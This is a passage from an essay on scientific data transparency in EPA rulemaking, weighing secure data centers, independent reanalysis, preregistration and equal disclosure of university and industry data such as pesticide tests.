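In a secure data center, approved researchers analyze records on a protected system and take away only results that staff have checked for private details. This suits large health studies best, because many teams can use the same system. But someone must decide who gets access, and critics will distrust a center that admits only friends of the original researchers. Some participants gave consent long before such centers existed.

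Independent reanalysis costs more per study but can settle more, as the review of the Six Cities and Cancer Society data did. That review cost about $900,000, which would be too much to spend on every study the EPA uses but is little compared with the cost of a regulation that runs to billions. The 2021 rule counted a completed reanalysis as grounds for an exemption, which was one of its better ideas and could survive without the rest of the rule.

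Preregistration means publishing the hypothesis and the planned analysis before seeing the results. It works well for experiments and less well for cohort studies, where researchers may have worked with the records for years. It would be especially useful for reanalyses. A critic who had to register a plan before getting the data could still find a real error, but could not quietly try dozens of adjustments and publish the one that made the harm seem to disappear. The same rule would stop a regulator's allies from searching for the adjustment that made the harm look largest.

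None of these methods is fair if it applies only to universities. The 2021 rule covered studies "regardless of who funded" them, an advance on the data laws of 1998 and 2000. But manufacturers often claim that their safety data are business secrets, and critics pointed out that the 2018 proposal could stop the EPA from using the tests that pesticide makers must submit. The agency answered that pesticide law would override the rule in any conflict. This was sensible, since the EPA should look at the tests before approving a pesticide, but it gave company data a protection that a university's air pollution study might not have had.

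Under equal disclosure, a company could keep a formula secret, but qualified outsiders could examine its animal and human data in a secure center, just as they could examine a university's medical records. The EPA took a small step in this direction in August 2026 by requesting the data behind studies of glyphosate.
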